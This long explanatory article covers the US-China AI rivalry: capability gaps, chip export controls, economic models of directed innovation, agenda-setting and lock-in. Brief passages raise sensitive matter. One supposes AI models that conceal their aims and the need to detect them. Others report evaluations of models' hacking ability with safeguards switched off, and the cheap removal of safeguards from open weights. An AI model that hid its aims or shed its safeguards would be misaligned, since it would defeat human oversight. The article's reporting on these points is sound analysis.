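# Superpower competition over the direction of technological innovation, and the role of narratives about AI

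## The powers, the technologies and the events behind the rivalry

The United States and China compete over frontier technologies, the most advanced in fields such as computing, telecommunications and space, and since about 2017 they have competed most over artificial intelligence (AI). They compete over the speed of innovation, or whose laboratories reach a given capability first, and over its direction, or which technologies research effort goes into. They also compete over which products and rules the rest of the world adopts. Politicians, companies and journalists in both countries often call this competition a race, but whether it is one is disputed.

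### Which states count

The political scientist William Fox popularised the word "superpower" in 1944 to describe the United States, the Soviet Union and the British Empire. There is no agreed test for a superpower in technology, but a workable one is whether a state and its companies can produce leading versions of the important technologies, and whether other states have to live with its decisions about them. The United States easily meets both conditions in AI. China also meets them, with the reservation that its developers still depend heavily on chips that foreign companies design or manufacture. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026), from a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, describes the two countries as "by far the largest players" in the industry.

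Other countries trail the United States and China in AI test scores. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a capability index. In spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 144 on it, Alibaba's Qwen3 about 139, and Mistral Medium 3, from France's best-known AI company, about 135. The European Union matters to the rivalry because it regulates a large market and because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Google DeepMind is based in Britain but has an American owner. Russia is a nuclear superpower with capable hackers but no AI developer near the frontier.

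### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Its core is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. This process repeats an enormous number of times. Developers then train the model further on human judgments of good answers and on tasks, such as programming and mathematics, where software can check the result.

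Training an AI model produces a file of weights. A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, which makes the model closed, or publish it for anyone to download, run and alter, which makes it open-weight. The leading American developers keep their best models closed. Most Chinese laboratories publish theirs and charge far less for using them, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China commission that advises Congress.

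Developing AI takes chips, data, talent and capital. Chips matter most because training a model requires a vast amount of arithmetic, and running it for millions of users takes even more chips. The American company Nvidia designs the ones most developers want. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took roughly a hundred times as much computation to train as the version of Qwen3 that Alibaba released the same month, although it rates the Grok figure as speculative. Grok 4 scored 147 and Qwen3 scored 145. More computation makes models more capable, but a developer with much less of it can stay close.

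One way to stay close is distillation, in which a developer trains on the answers of somebody else's stronger model as well as on text and code from the internet. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models in this way, through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The report is hostile to China throughout, and its "much" is hard to quantify. Luong gives more weight to the open approach itself, in which many people adopt a free model, their modifications improve it, and more people then adopt it. By March 2026 developers had built over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

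Talent is harder to count. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, lists China's strengths as its industrial base, plentiful sector-specific data and mid-level talent. Ng was interviewed for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer. China and the United States now differ most in capital, which pays for everything else.

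### Civilian tools with military uses, and two words for the future

The simplest reason governments treat commercial AI models as a security matter is that a model that can repair a program can also look for flaws that let an intruder in. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed a largely autonomous espionage campaign in which China-affiliated actors targeted 30 organisations and penetrated several. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* (May 2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites that case and also reports that Chinese-linked firms have used AI on publicly available information to sell details of US force movements. The data-centre chips that train a shopping assistant can also train a system for picking targets, so a government has trouble denying a rival the military use while allowing the commercial one.

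Two terms for possible future systems recur throughout the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every such task. Some American policymakers expect that whoever builds such systems first will hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The usual Chinese term for AGI has less of this connotation. Transformer notes that it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests broad use across many sectors. Since September 2026 the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for AI in general, so an official who uses the phrase may be talking about an ordinary chatbot.

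### From 2017 to January 2025

Five events come up again and again when people explain how the rivalry began.

- July 2017: China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the aim of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles took it as a challenge, and a sponsored article by the contractor Booz Allen and CSIS compared the moment to the space race.
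- September 2017: Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Americans have quoted the line ever since as evidence of what their rivals want, usually without his next thought, that nobody should have a monopoly.
- March 2021: The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commission was largely reading Chinese intentions, and among its proposals were tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, which Beijing met in practice nineteen months later.
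- October 2022: The Biden administration imposed export controls, legal limits on selling specified goods or knowledge abroad, on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Beijing called this an abuse meant to preserve American technological dominance and took the case to the World Trade Organization that December.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems in steps before it answers, on the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI lead, said R1 showed that "the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

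Transformer, the source for much of the American side of this history, calls the race overstated. But the events show each government treating the other's move as a reason for its own next one. R1 is the odd case because it was a private company's product. By one later estimate it was 130 days behind the best American models, and within days of its release people in Washington were using it to argue about domestic regulation.

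### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

That estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). He takes a model's score on an index of many tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had 337, a score a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On this measure, China is about three months behind the United States overall but about three months ahead in models anyone can download.

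The 93-day lag depends on the date of the count. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears. Raschka can count only public models, and laboratories may have stronger private ones.

Longer data series point to a narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, never by less than four or more than 14. For 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whatever their country, lag closed ones by four months on average. The gap has narrowed less than some accounts suggest. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) says China has gone from "up to five years behind" to a few months behind, but Epoch AI has recorded no lag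 close to five years since 2023.

Estimates of America's lead have swung more widely with individual releases. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, in a popular ranking of text answers, at 40% lower cost. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By Raschka's method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, so America still led, but by much less than its officials had assumed.

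The same model did far worse at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing bodies gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked it to build working attacks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would have done less.

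By the autumn another Chinese developer, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), had a stronger model for this kind of work, GLM-5.3. The House Homeland Security Committee cites it to argue that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. But the committee compares it with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from five months earlier, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, so the lag has hardly vanished. The committee's argument about access is stronger. Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back from general release as too dangerous, whereas anyone can download Zhipu's weights and remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

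Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford's yearly AI Index, puts the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gives a figure of around 3%. Such figures depend on how a test spaces its scores. On the index Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 8% below the leader. A gap in months is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show how much a rival could do with the extra time.

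The financial gap between the two countries is much wider. Rhodium Group surveyed 13 Chinese companies and expects their spending on AI infrastructure to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan, or $139 billion. It puts American investment in data centres at around $800 billion. The two figures do not cover exactly the same things, but Rhodium estimates that overall China's build-out is 15–20% of the American one. The gap in income is even wider, with all of China's AI models together bringing in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report between them, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). DeepSeek's founder said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models" (Stan, *China's AI financing gap*, 2026).

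American companies are also under financial strain. At five of the largest, free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They have covered the difference largely by borrowing, mostly through long-term bonds, while Chinese firms rely on bank loans and the stock market.

Rhodium made its forecast in September, before the US Commerce Department tightened its rules in November on Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Renting had been their main way around the export controls. People familiar with the companies' plans now expect AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and Moonshot has warned that its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of every six months, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*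 (2026). The three-month gap of early December may widen, because it reflects models that Chinese laboratories trained before the tighter rules had much effect.

A lead of a few months, held by the side that spends five or six times as much, can look narrow or comfortable depending on what the United States and China are competing for: a single decisive capability, the widest use of their products, or the power to set the direction of everyone else's research. It also depends on the narratives that governments and companies tell about AI, whom those narratives persuade, and what they lead people to build. Another question is whether the two countries can still cooperate on making the technology safe if each believes it must not slow down.

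## What it means to compete over the direction of innovation

The direction of innovation is what researchers work on. The three-month gap between the best American and Chinese models measures the rate of innovation, not its direction. A company with a thousand engineers can have them train a larger model or make last year's model run on a phone. The payroll is the same either way, but the company's products will differ, and in time so will the products of everyone who builds on its work.

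Diffusion, the spread of a technology's use across an economy, is also distinct, because a country can invent something and then make little use of it. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, prefers to talk about winning "the AI future" rather than the AI race, because the future depends on both building models and getting companies and workers to use them.

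Diffusion can also look different depending on where one measures it. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) searched scientific papers and US patents for the names of AI models. American and Chinese researchers mentioned Chinese open models at similar rates, but US patents often named American models and almost never named Chinese open ones. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal and commercial caution keeps the Chinese names out. Timing may explain part of the gap, since US patent applications normally stay secret for eighteen months and the Chinese models became popular later than ChatGPT or Llama.

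When a government acts on the rate, direction or diffusion of a technology, it usually affects the other two as well. The US government meant its chip controls to slow China down, but some critics say they mainly changed the direction of Chinese research. Judging that claim requires some explanation of why researchers work on the problems they do.

### Research goes where it pays

The standard account comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*. In his model, production uses two inputs, and inventors choose which of them to make more productive. Let input 1 be computing and input 2 skilled labour. The reward for an invention that improves computing, relative to one that improves labour, is

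V₁/V₂ = (p₁/p₂)^(1/β) × (Q₁/Q₂)

Here V is the value of owning the invention, p is the price of the goods made with each input, and Q is the amount of each input in use. The share of those goods' revenue that goes to the input is β, which is between 0 and 1, so the exponent 1/β magnifies any difference in price.

The price ratio produces what Acemoglu calls the price effect. When computing is scarce, its products sell for more, so an invention that gets more out of each chip is worth more. The quantity ratio produces the market-size effect, in which an invention earns more when there are many chips to use it on. A chip shortage therefore raises the reward for chip-saving research through prices and lowers it through market size.

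Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily users can replace one input with the other. Once prices have adjusted, and with existing technology held fixed, the relative reward varies with (Q₁/Q₂)^((σ−1)/σ). If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and research goes to the scarcer input, while if σ is above 1, it goes to the more plentiful one. So a developer whose engineers can do little without more chips will work on getting more out of the chips it has, while one that can make up for missing chips with better-chosen data will work on the data. Economists disagree about which case describes AI.

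To illustrate the price effect, suppose a developer needs 100 units of computing at $1 million each, and a $60 million research project would halve that need. The project would save $50 million, so it is not worth doing. It becomes worth doing once the price exceeds $1.2 million a unit. If export controls raise the effective price to $3 million, counting delays, middlemen and inferior substitutes, the same project would save $150 million.

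The example assumes that the developer still wants 100 units at the higher price. If the price makes it scale back to 30, halving the need saves only 15 units, or $45 million, and the research again costs more than it saves. This market-size effect also gives the company's American competitor a reason to pursue efficiency, since it may need 1,000 units at $1 million each and would save $500 million from the same research. Acemoglu's theory therefore gives no reason to expect American laboratories to neglect efficiency. A safer prediction is that controls make some projects worthwhile in China that would otherwise have lost money, especially projects suited to the chips Chinese companies can still get.

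On average, the controls raised the effective price of chips by far less than a factor of three. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) estimate that the controls cut US chip exports to China by 21%, about as much as an export tax of 4–7% would have. At 7%, the project in the example would save $53.5 million, still not enough to make it pay. But Bonnet and colleagues had to use broad customs categories, which mix AI processors with other kinds of chip. For the most advanced processors, which some Chinese buyers could not legally get at any price, the effective increase must have been far larger.

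### How rivals distort each other's choices

In Acemoglu's model, inventors respond to prices but do not race each other to the same discovery. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) adds this race and finds two distortions. Firms hurry towards easy projects of lower value, and favour difficult inventions when they can keep more of the benefit. Both can happen even when the total amount of research is optimal.

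*Crises and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2020) gives a simple example of how competition can hurry laboratories into a worse invention. There are two possible inventions, and whichever arrives first makes the other worthless. One takes a year and is worth 90 after a discount for the wait, while the other is available immediately and is worth 20. A single laboratory would choose the better invention. If N laboratories all work on it, each has a one-in-N chance of winning and so expects 90/N. With four laboratories, each expects 22.5, so they all stay. With five, each expects only 18, so any one of them does better by switching to the quick invention, and the world gets an invention worth 20 instead of one worth 90.

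N is the number of laboratories, not states. If the United States and China each ran a single national project, each would expect 45 and neither would switch. By this logic, much of the distortion in AI comes from competition among companies within each country, and rivalry between the two governments adds to it mainly by drawing in more companies.

*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) adds entry to the model by letting firms decide whether to join. It also lets the second invention keep some of its value after the first arrives. A larger prize then attracts more firms, so each firm puts more weight on finishing first and less on having the best invention. Someone directing all the firms for the common good would instead have them pursue the most valuable projects, because with so many firms working, even hard projects finish soon.

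Bryan and colleagues tested their model on Covid-19 drugs in the first half of 2020, before large government subsidies began. Vaccines were more valuable than treatments but harder and slower to develop. They estimate that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines under an ideal allocation. Only a small part of that gap (10.2%) remains if they assume that companies earned the full social value of their inventions, so racing explains much less of the shortfall than vaccine makers' inability to charge what a vaccine is worth to society.

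Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, assume instead that the number of researchers is fixed, everyone knows what each problem is worth, and each researcher joins the line of work with the highest expected payoff per head. Suppose one problem is worth 3 and another 1.5. One researcher working alone solves either problem with probability 3/8, while two working on the same problem solve it with probability only 1/2, because they partly duplicate each other's work. The expected total is 1.69 if the two researchers split up and 1.5 if both take the bigger problem, so they should split up. But each expects 0.75 from sharing the bigger problem and only 0.56 from working alone on the smaller one, so both choose the bigger one.

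When there are many researchers, they keep joining a popular line of research until its average payoff falls to the level available elsewhere. Society would benefit most if they stopped sooner, when the marginal payoff, meaning what one more researcher adds, falls to that level. The marginal payoff is lower because part of a newcomer's expected winnings would otherwise have gone to colleagues. In a rough calculation, Hopenhayn and Squintani find that an ideal allocation would yield up to about 20% more than the market does, and they think the losses can be far larger once researchers also move between problems. Patents do not help, because they give rights over solutions, while the crowding is over unsolved problems.

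The apparent conflict between the two models is mostly one of vocabulary. In Bryan and Lemus, racers choose lesser projects, while in Hopenhayn and Squintani they crowd into "hot" ones, meaning those with a high expected return per researcher after costs. An easy problem of modest value can therefore be as hot as a hard one of great value. The models do differ on duplication. Bryan and Lemus assume that researchers never duplicate each other's work and can switch projects at no cost. Under those assumptions, everyone should work on the most valuable problem together, and the crowding that Hopenhayn and Squintani describe might not be a fault.

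In AI, the obvious candidate for a hot research line is the next general-purpose model to top the public rankings. It takes months to build, customers pay for it immediately, and several laboratories duplicate one another's training runs in secret. A very different architecture might be worth more, but its inventor could spend five years on it while competitors took the customers. None of these economic models includes a government that values coming first beyond what the invention itself is worth. That motive should strengthen the pull towards whatever can be finished soonest.

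### What chip controls did to Chinese research

DeepSeek is the most commonly cited example of export controls changing the direction of research. It trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with the 2022 export rules and that exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the version sold elsewhere. This matters because training splits the work across thousands of chips, which hold different layers of the model or process different batches of text and must constantly exchange results. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how DeepSeek reportedly reorganised this traffic so that a few thousand H800s could work around the slow connections. This is the best evidence that the controls changed what engineers worked on, because the export rules had created the problem they were solving.

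DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. However, Stan reported in 2026 that Liang had said DeepSeek cannot afford to train the largest models, which suggests that money is a problem. A company short of money would economise on computing even without chip restrictions.

Other efficiency work fits the prediction less closely. In quantization, developers store each of a model's weights with fewer digits. A 4-bit version takes a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, usually with some loss of quality. Alibaba has pushed 4-bit versions of Qwen, and Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking around the format. But Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that American laboratories and chipmakers are pursuing 4-bit formats too, as one would expect given their enormous computing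 bills. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), from Hugging Face, whose site hosts most open models, says only that scarcity "likely incentivized" many Chinese innovations.

Jin and colleagues looked for the effect by counting how often programmers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in the weeks around four American policy events from August 2022 to December 2024. After the events, copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week in the group they associate with China and by 0.012 in the American group. The difference is large in relative terms, but it comes to about one extra copy per project every eight weeks. They inferred nationality from the time of day when each copy was made. GitHub's records normally use universal time, and if these did, the group they call Chinese includes people copying code during European and Indian office hours. DeepSeek's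 release of V3 in the fourth week after the December 2024 rule could also have increased copying by itself.

Jin and colleagues also counted papers on compression, cheaper training, running models on phones and similar topics. Since the third quarter of 2022, China's output on these topics has grown relative to America's, as the theory predicts. But the researchers compared numbers of papers rather than shares of each country's research. China was publishing more AI papers of every kind, so its count probably also rose on topics unrelated to chips. They present the result as an association, which is all it shows.

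An older rule provides stronger causal evidence. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods with military uses. Officials had listed 77 product categories but dropped 18 before the rule took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The restricted firms' research spending rose by 49.1% relative to the others, and their patent applications by 41.3%. Patents in the restricted technologies rose by 65.1%, but patents on other subjects also rose by 41.6%, so these firms did more research in general and shifted it only moderately toward the restricted technologies. The shift was much larger among their Chinese suppliers, whose patent applications related to the restricted goods more than quadrupled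 while their other applications barely changed.

Officials chose the 18 categories they dropped because those goods had less military relevance, and Beijing may have been subsidising the militarily relevant ones anyway. Patent counts are also a poor measure of patent quality. Still, the pattern appears with the roles reversed. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) found that after China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, the industries most exposed to the cut did more rare-earth-related innovation than less exposed ones.

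For AI there are several other explanations, and each is probably partly right. China was turning to its own science well before 2022. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) reports that the home-produced share of the research behind Chinese patents rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025, overtaking the American share in 2021. Chinese policy had also favoured open-source software since at least the 2021 five-year plan, so the turn to open models had official support before any AI chip was hard to buy. Beijing has also caused part of the chip scarcity itself. By May 2026 Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a better chip than the H800, and Chinese companies wanted it, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that Beijing was holding up the deal because it feared deeper dependence on American technology.

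The export controls very likely caused some of China's efficiency research, and clearly caused the part that worked around the H800's limitations. Nobody has shown how much of the rest would have happened anyway. Greater efficiency has not removed the need for hardware. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, one of the DigiChina contributors, writes that China's top AI companies still want more computing power, especially for work where domestic chips are no real substitute.

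The larger change of direction may be in hardware. Bonnet and colleagues found that while American chip exports fell, other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66.2% on average, and the European Union's rose by 139%. China was buying equipment to make its own chips, partly because of long-standing industrial plans, but most of the increase came after the rules of October 2022 and November 2023.

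### Can a state choose the direction?

Beijing had been trying for years to replace foreign chips with domestic ones. Its Made in China 2025 programme funded semiconductors heavily, yet domestic chips met only about 30% of Chinese demand in 2025, far below the target, and customers showed little interest in the more advanced local products. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the foreign controls spurred officials and companies to act in a way the programme had not. If so, Washington helped Beijing steer Chinese industry towards a goal that Washington opposed. Subsidies had made local chips cheaper to produce, but customers had no reason to buy them until they risked losing access to foreign ones.

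The economist Mariana Mazzucato is the best-known advocate of deliberately steering innovation. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she pointed out that American public agencies paid for much of the early work behind the internet, satellite navigation, touchscreens and voice assistants, which Apple later combined in the iPhone. Private investors had avoided this research because it was too uncertain and slow. *Mission Economy* (2021) uses the Moon landing as a model and proposes that governments set a concrete goal and fund many competing routes to it, instead of favouring a particular company or industry.

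The usual objection is that governments choose badly. Officials know less than the people doing the work, companies lobby them, and cancelling a failed project embarrasses them. Tracing the iPhone's parts back to their origins also turns up only the public investments that succeeded. In 1982 Japan began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year national programme to build specialised computers for logical reasoning as a route to AI. Ordinary computers improved faster than the specialised ones, and AI eventually advanced by a different method.

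Bryan and Lemus argue that correcting the direction of research requires a policy that accounts for inventions firms could have made but did not. Patents and prizes fail because they reward only inventions that exist. The requirement makes the problem look harder still, because an official who wants to do better has to estimate the value of things nobody has invented, the kind of judgement critics of industrial policy distrust most.

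A government can avoid some of this by specifying the result and leaving the method open. From May 2020, the American programme Operation Warp Speed funded half a dozen Covid-19 vaccines that used three technologies. The government did not need to know which would work, only that vaccines were worth more than companies could earn from them. Bryan and colleagues recommend tools of this kind, such as advance purchase commitments and subsidies for the neglected type of project, and would also let competitors do research jointly. Hopenhayn and Squintani likewise want funders to favour the less profitable lines of research. Raising the reward for everyone in the field would make matters worse by attracting more competitors. A state that responds to a rival by making all AI work more profitable may therefore speed up progress but worsen its direction.

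### The work that a rivalry leaves out

These models imply that competing laboratories will neglect AI research that is slow or that largely benefits other people. But companies still pay for some safety research, because models that follow instructions reliably sell better. Rivalry also gives governments a reason to want safety research. The American and British testing bodies, for example, tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities because they wanted to know what a Chinese model could do.

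Other safety work has no such buyer. A dependable method for detecting that a model is concealing its aims would protect everyone who uses AI, including the customers of competing companies, and its inventor could charge for only a fraction of that. The same goes for techniques that would let one country check what another is training without seeing its secrets. In Bryan and Lemus's terms, these are inventions whose makers would capture a small part of the social value, and in the vaccine study that problem mattered far more than racing did. It would exist without any rivalry between states. Rivalry makes it worse if it draws money and researchers towards the next model release. (Whether racing also makes developers careless with their own products is a separate question.)

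Any figure for the shortfall in AI safety research would be a guess. Bryan and colleagues could estimate the shortfall for vaccines because they had records of hundreds of projects and could clearly distinguish vaccines from treatments. Safety research is harder to measure because much of it also makes models more useful, and people disagree about what to count.

Public funding is the standard way to support research that benefits everyone, but rivalry makes governments see less reason to provide it. An American grant for cheaper training methods helps Chinese developers as soon as somebody publishes the results, and an official who wants to stay ahead will see that as a drawback. Work on preventing accidents should be an exception, since Americans benefit when Chinese systems are less likely to fail dangerously. But officials will see it that way only if they fear an accident in the other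 country more than they fear that country's success.

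## How a state sets the technological agenda for others

Suppose a health ministry is buying an AI model. It may choose a Chinese one because it is the best product for the price. It may be coerced into buying an American one by a US threat to withhold chips, or persuaded by American officials that theirs is safer. In each case, the ministry is already looking for a large general-purpose chatbot because summits and rankings focus on chatbots, even though a small program that reads X-rays offline might serve its clinics better.

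A state sets the technological agenda for others when it determines which technologies, problems and rules they treat as important. In practice, this happens alongside good products, threats and arguments. A rough test is whether another country's ministry would keep looking for the same kind of system, and judging it by the same criteria, if the sponsoring state's product fell behind and its threats stopped. If so, someone else has set the ministry's agenda.

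### Power before the decision

In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that a group has power if it can confine debate to questions that do not threaten it. They criticised colleagues for overlooking this and measuring power by who won disputed decisions. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Other governments can still discuss such control, but few will spend years drafting a treaty that the leading AI power has refused in advance.

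Critics of Bachrach and Baratz replied that nobody can observe a decision that doesn't happen. An issue may be missing from the agenda because a powerful state blocked it, or because hardly anyone cared. The claim that a state blocked an issue is convincing only where someone raised the issue and someone else stopped it, as Kratsios did in public.

The economist Susan Strange widened the idea in *States and Markets* (1988). She defined relational power as the ability to make another state do something it would otherwise not do, and structural power as the ability to decide how things are done, so that others have to operate within a framework they did not choose. She located structural power in security, production, finance and knowledge. A good example in AI is CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Researchers everywhere learned it and wrote their tools for it, so a rival chipmaker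 has to imitate CUDA or persuade customers to rewrite their code. This is part of why American chip controls hurt the countries they target, although no official in Washington planned it.

### Inventing first or spreading widely

Setting the agenda is worth little if it doesn't make a country stronger, and scholars disagree about what does. *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), by George Modelski and William Thompson, tied the rise of great powers to dominance in new industries. The first country to dominate a new industry earns exceptional profits until others catch up, and on this view AI laboratories matter most.

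The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the technologies that decide great-power transitions are general-purpose ones, such as electricity and computing, and that they bring large gains only after spreading through many industries, which takes decades. American factories got most of their gains from electricity in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations. The advantage therefore goes to the country that trains large numbers of ordinary engineers and connects them with businesses.

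Ding tests the argument on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, the sort of new industry emphasised in the older theory, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits its wider use of machine tools and its broad base of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, which Ding attributes to the faster spread of computing through the American economy.

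Ding's theory rests on only three cases, and each has other explanations (Japan also had a financial crash and a much smaller population). The theory also assumes that inventors cannot keep a lead long enough to make diffusion irrelevant. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a small lead might grow instead of shrinking. If that does not happen, Ding's account implies that persuading foreigners to adopt their AI brings both superpowers revenue and influence, but matters less than getting their own hospitals and factories to use it well.

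### How the worse technology can win

Early adoption of a technology can also lock in later adopters. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this process in "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989). In his model, adopters choose one at a time, and each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because there are more trained staff, spare parts and compatible products. Small chance events decide which technology gets ahead in the model, but a state can use money to put one ahead.

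In a simple model, ten countries choose in turn between two systems, A and B. A country that chooses A gains 10, plus 1 for each earlier adopter of A. A country that chooses B gains 12, plus 1 for each earlier adopter of B. Without intervention, the first country picks B, and so does every country after it. Now suppose A's home government pays the first three countries to choose A.

| Country | Value of A | Value of B | Payment needed to choose A |
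|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 12 | just over 2 |
| 2nd | 11 | 12 | just over 1 |
| 3rd | 12 | 12 | a token sum |
| 4th | 13 | 12 | none |
| 10th | 19 | 12 | none |

From the fourth country on, each country chooses A without the sponsor's help. None of them makes a mistake, because A is by then the better choice for each. But the ten countries together get 145 from A, when they would have got 165 from B, and the sponsor has spent little more than 3.

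Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that this happens often. In "The Fable of the Keys" (1990), they re-examined the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found only weak evidence that a better layout had lost out. They also argued that if a better technology is worth much more, somebody can profit by paying people to switch. In the example of countries choosing between A and B, B's sponsor can win over the fourth country by paying it just over 1 and the fifth by paying it a token sum, after which the sixth chooses B without payment. If the sponsor waits until seven countries have chosen A, it must pay the eighth more than 5.

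Compatibility can prevent lock-in. If users of B can also use everything built for A, the number of earlier adopters gives neither an advantage, and B wins on merit. Many AI developers accept requests in the same format, so a customer can often replace one model with another in an afternoon. Replacing a data centre's chips and the software written for them takes years, so a state that hopes to lock others in has better prospects with hardware than with AI models.

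### Official targets and technical standards

Companies can tell from an official target where a government will spend money, and rivals may then feel they must match the target, even though it isn't binding abroad. In August 2025, China's State Council set such a target in its "AI Plus" plan, which calls for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% use across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan reflects a view of AI as a contest over adoption, similar to Ding's.

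A technology target can fail because the country misses it, or backfire because it attracts too much attention. Made in China 2025 had both problems. China missed the programme's chip goals, and the first Trump administration used the programme to justify tariffs in 2018. In March 2019, the Chinese premier left it out of his annual report to parliament.

Technical standards are a more binding way to set the agenda. A standard is a shared specification, such as the one that lets any phone connect to any mast. Companies are nominally free to ignore it, but under World Trade Organization rules, members must base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a standard drafted largely by company engineers can become part of national law. Companies whose patents cover part of a standard also collect royalties from everyone who complies with it.

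A government can win international approval for a technical standard without getting other countries to use it. In 2000, the UN's telecommunications agency approved TD-SCDMA, a standard for third-generation mobile phones developed in China. China Mobile built a huge network with it, but almost no operator abroad adopted it.

### Huawei and 5G

For 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, Chinese companies worked on the common global standard instead. The body that writes it, 3GPP, takes technical proposals from companies and usually decides by consensus. In 2016 its members chose how phones would correct errors in a radio signal. They adopted a method favoured by the American company Qualcomm for the data itself, and polar codes for the control signals. The Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan had invented polar codes, and Huawei had championed them. Huawei thus secured a place for its preferred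 technology in the standard and a claim to royalties, which it capped in 2021 at $2.50 a phone.

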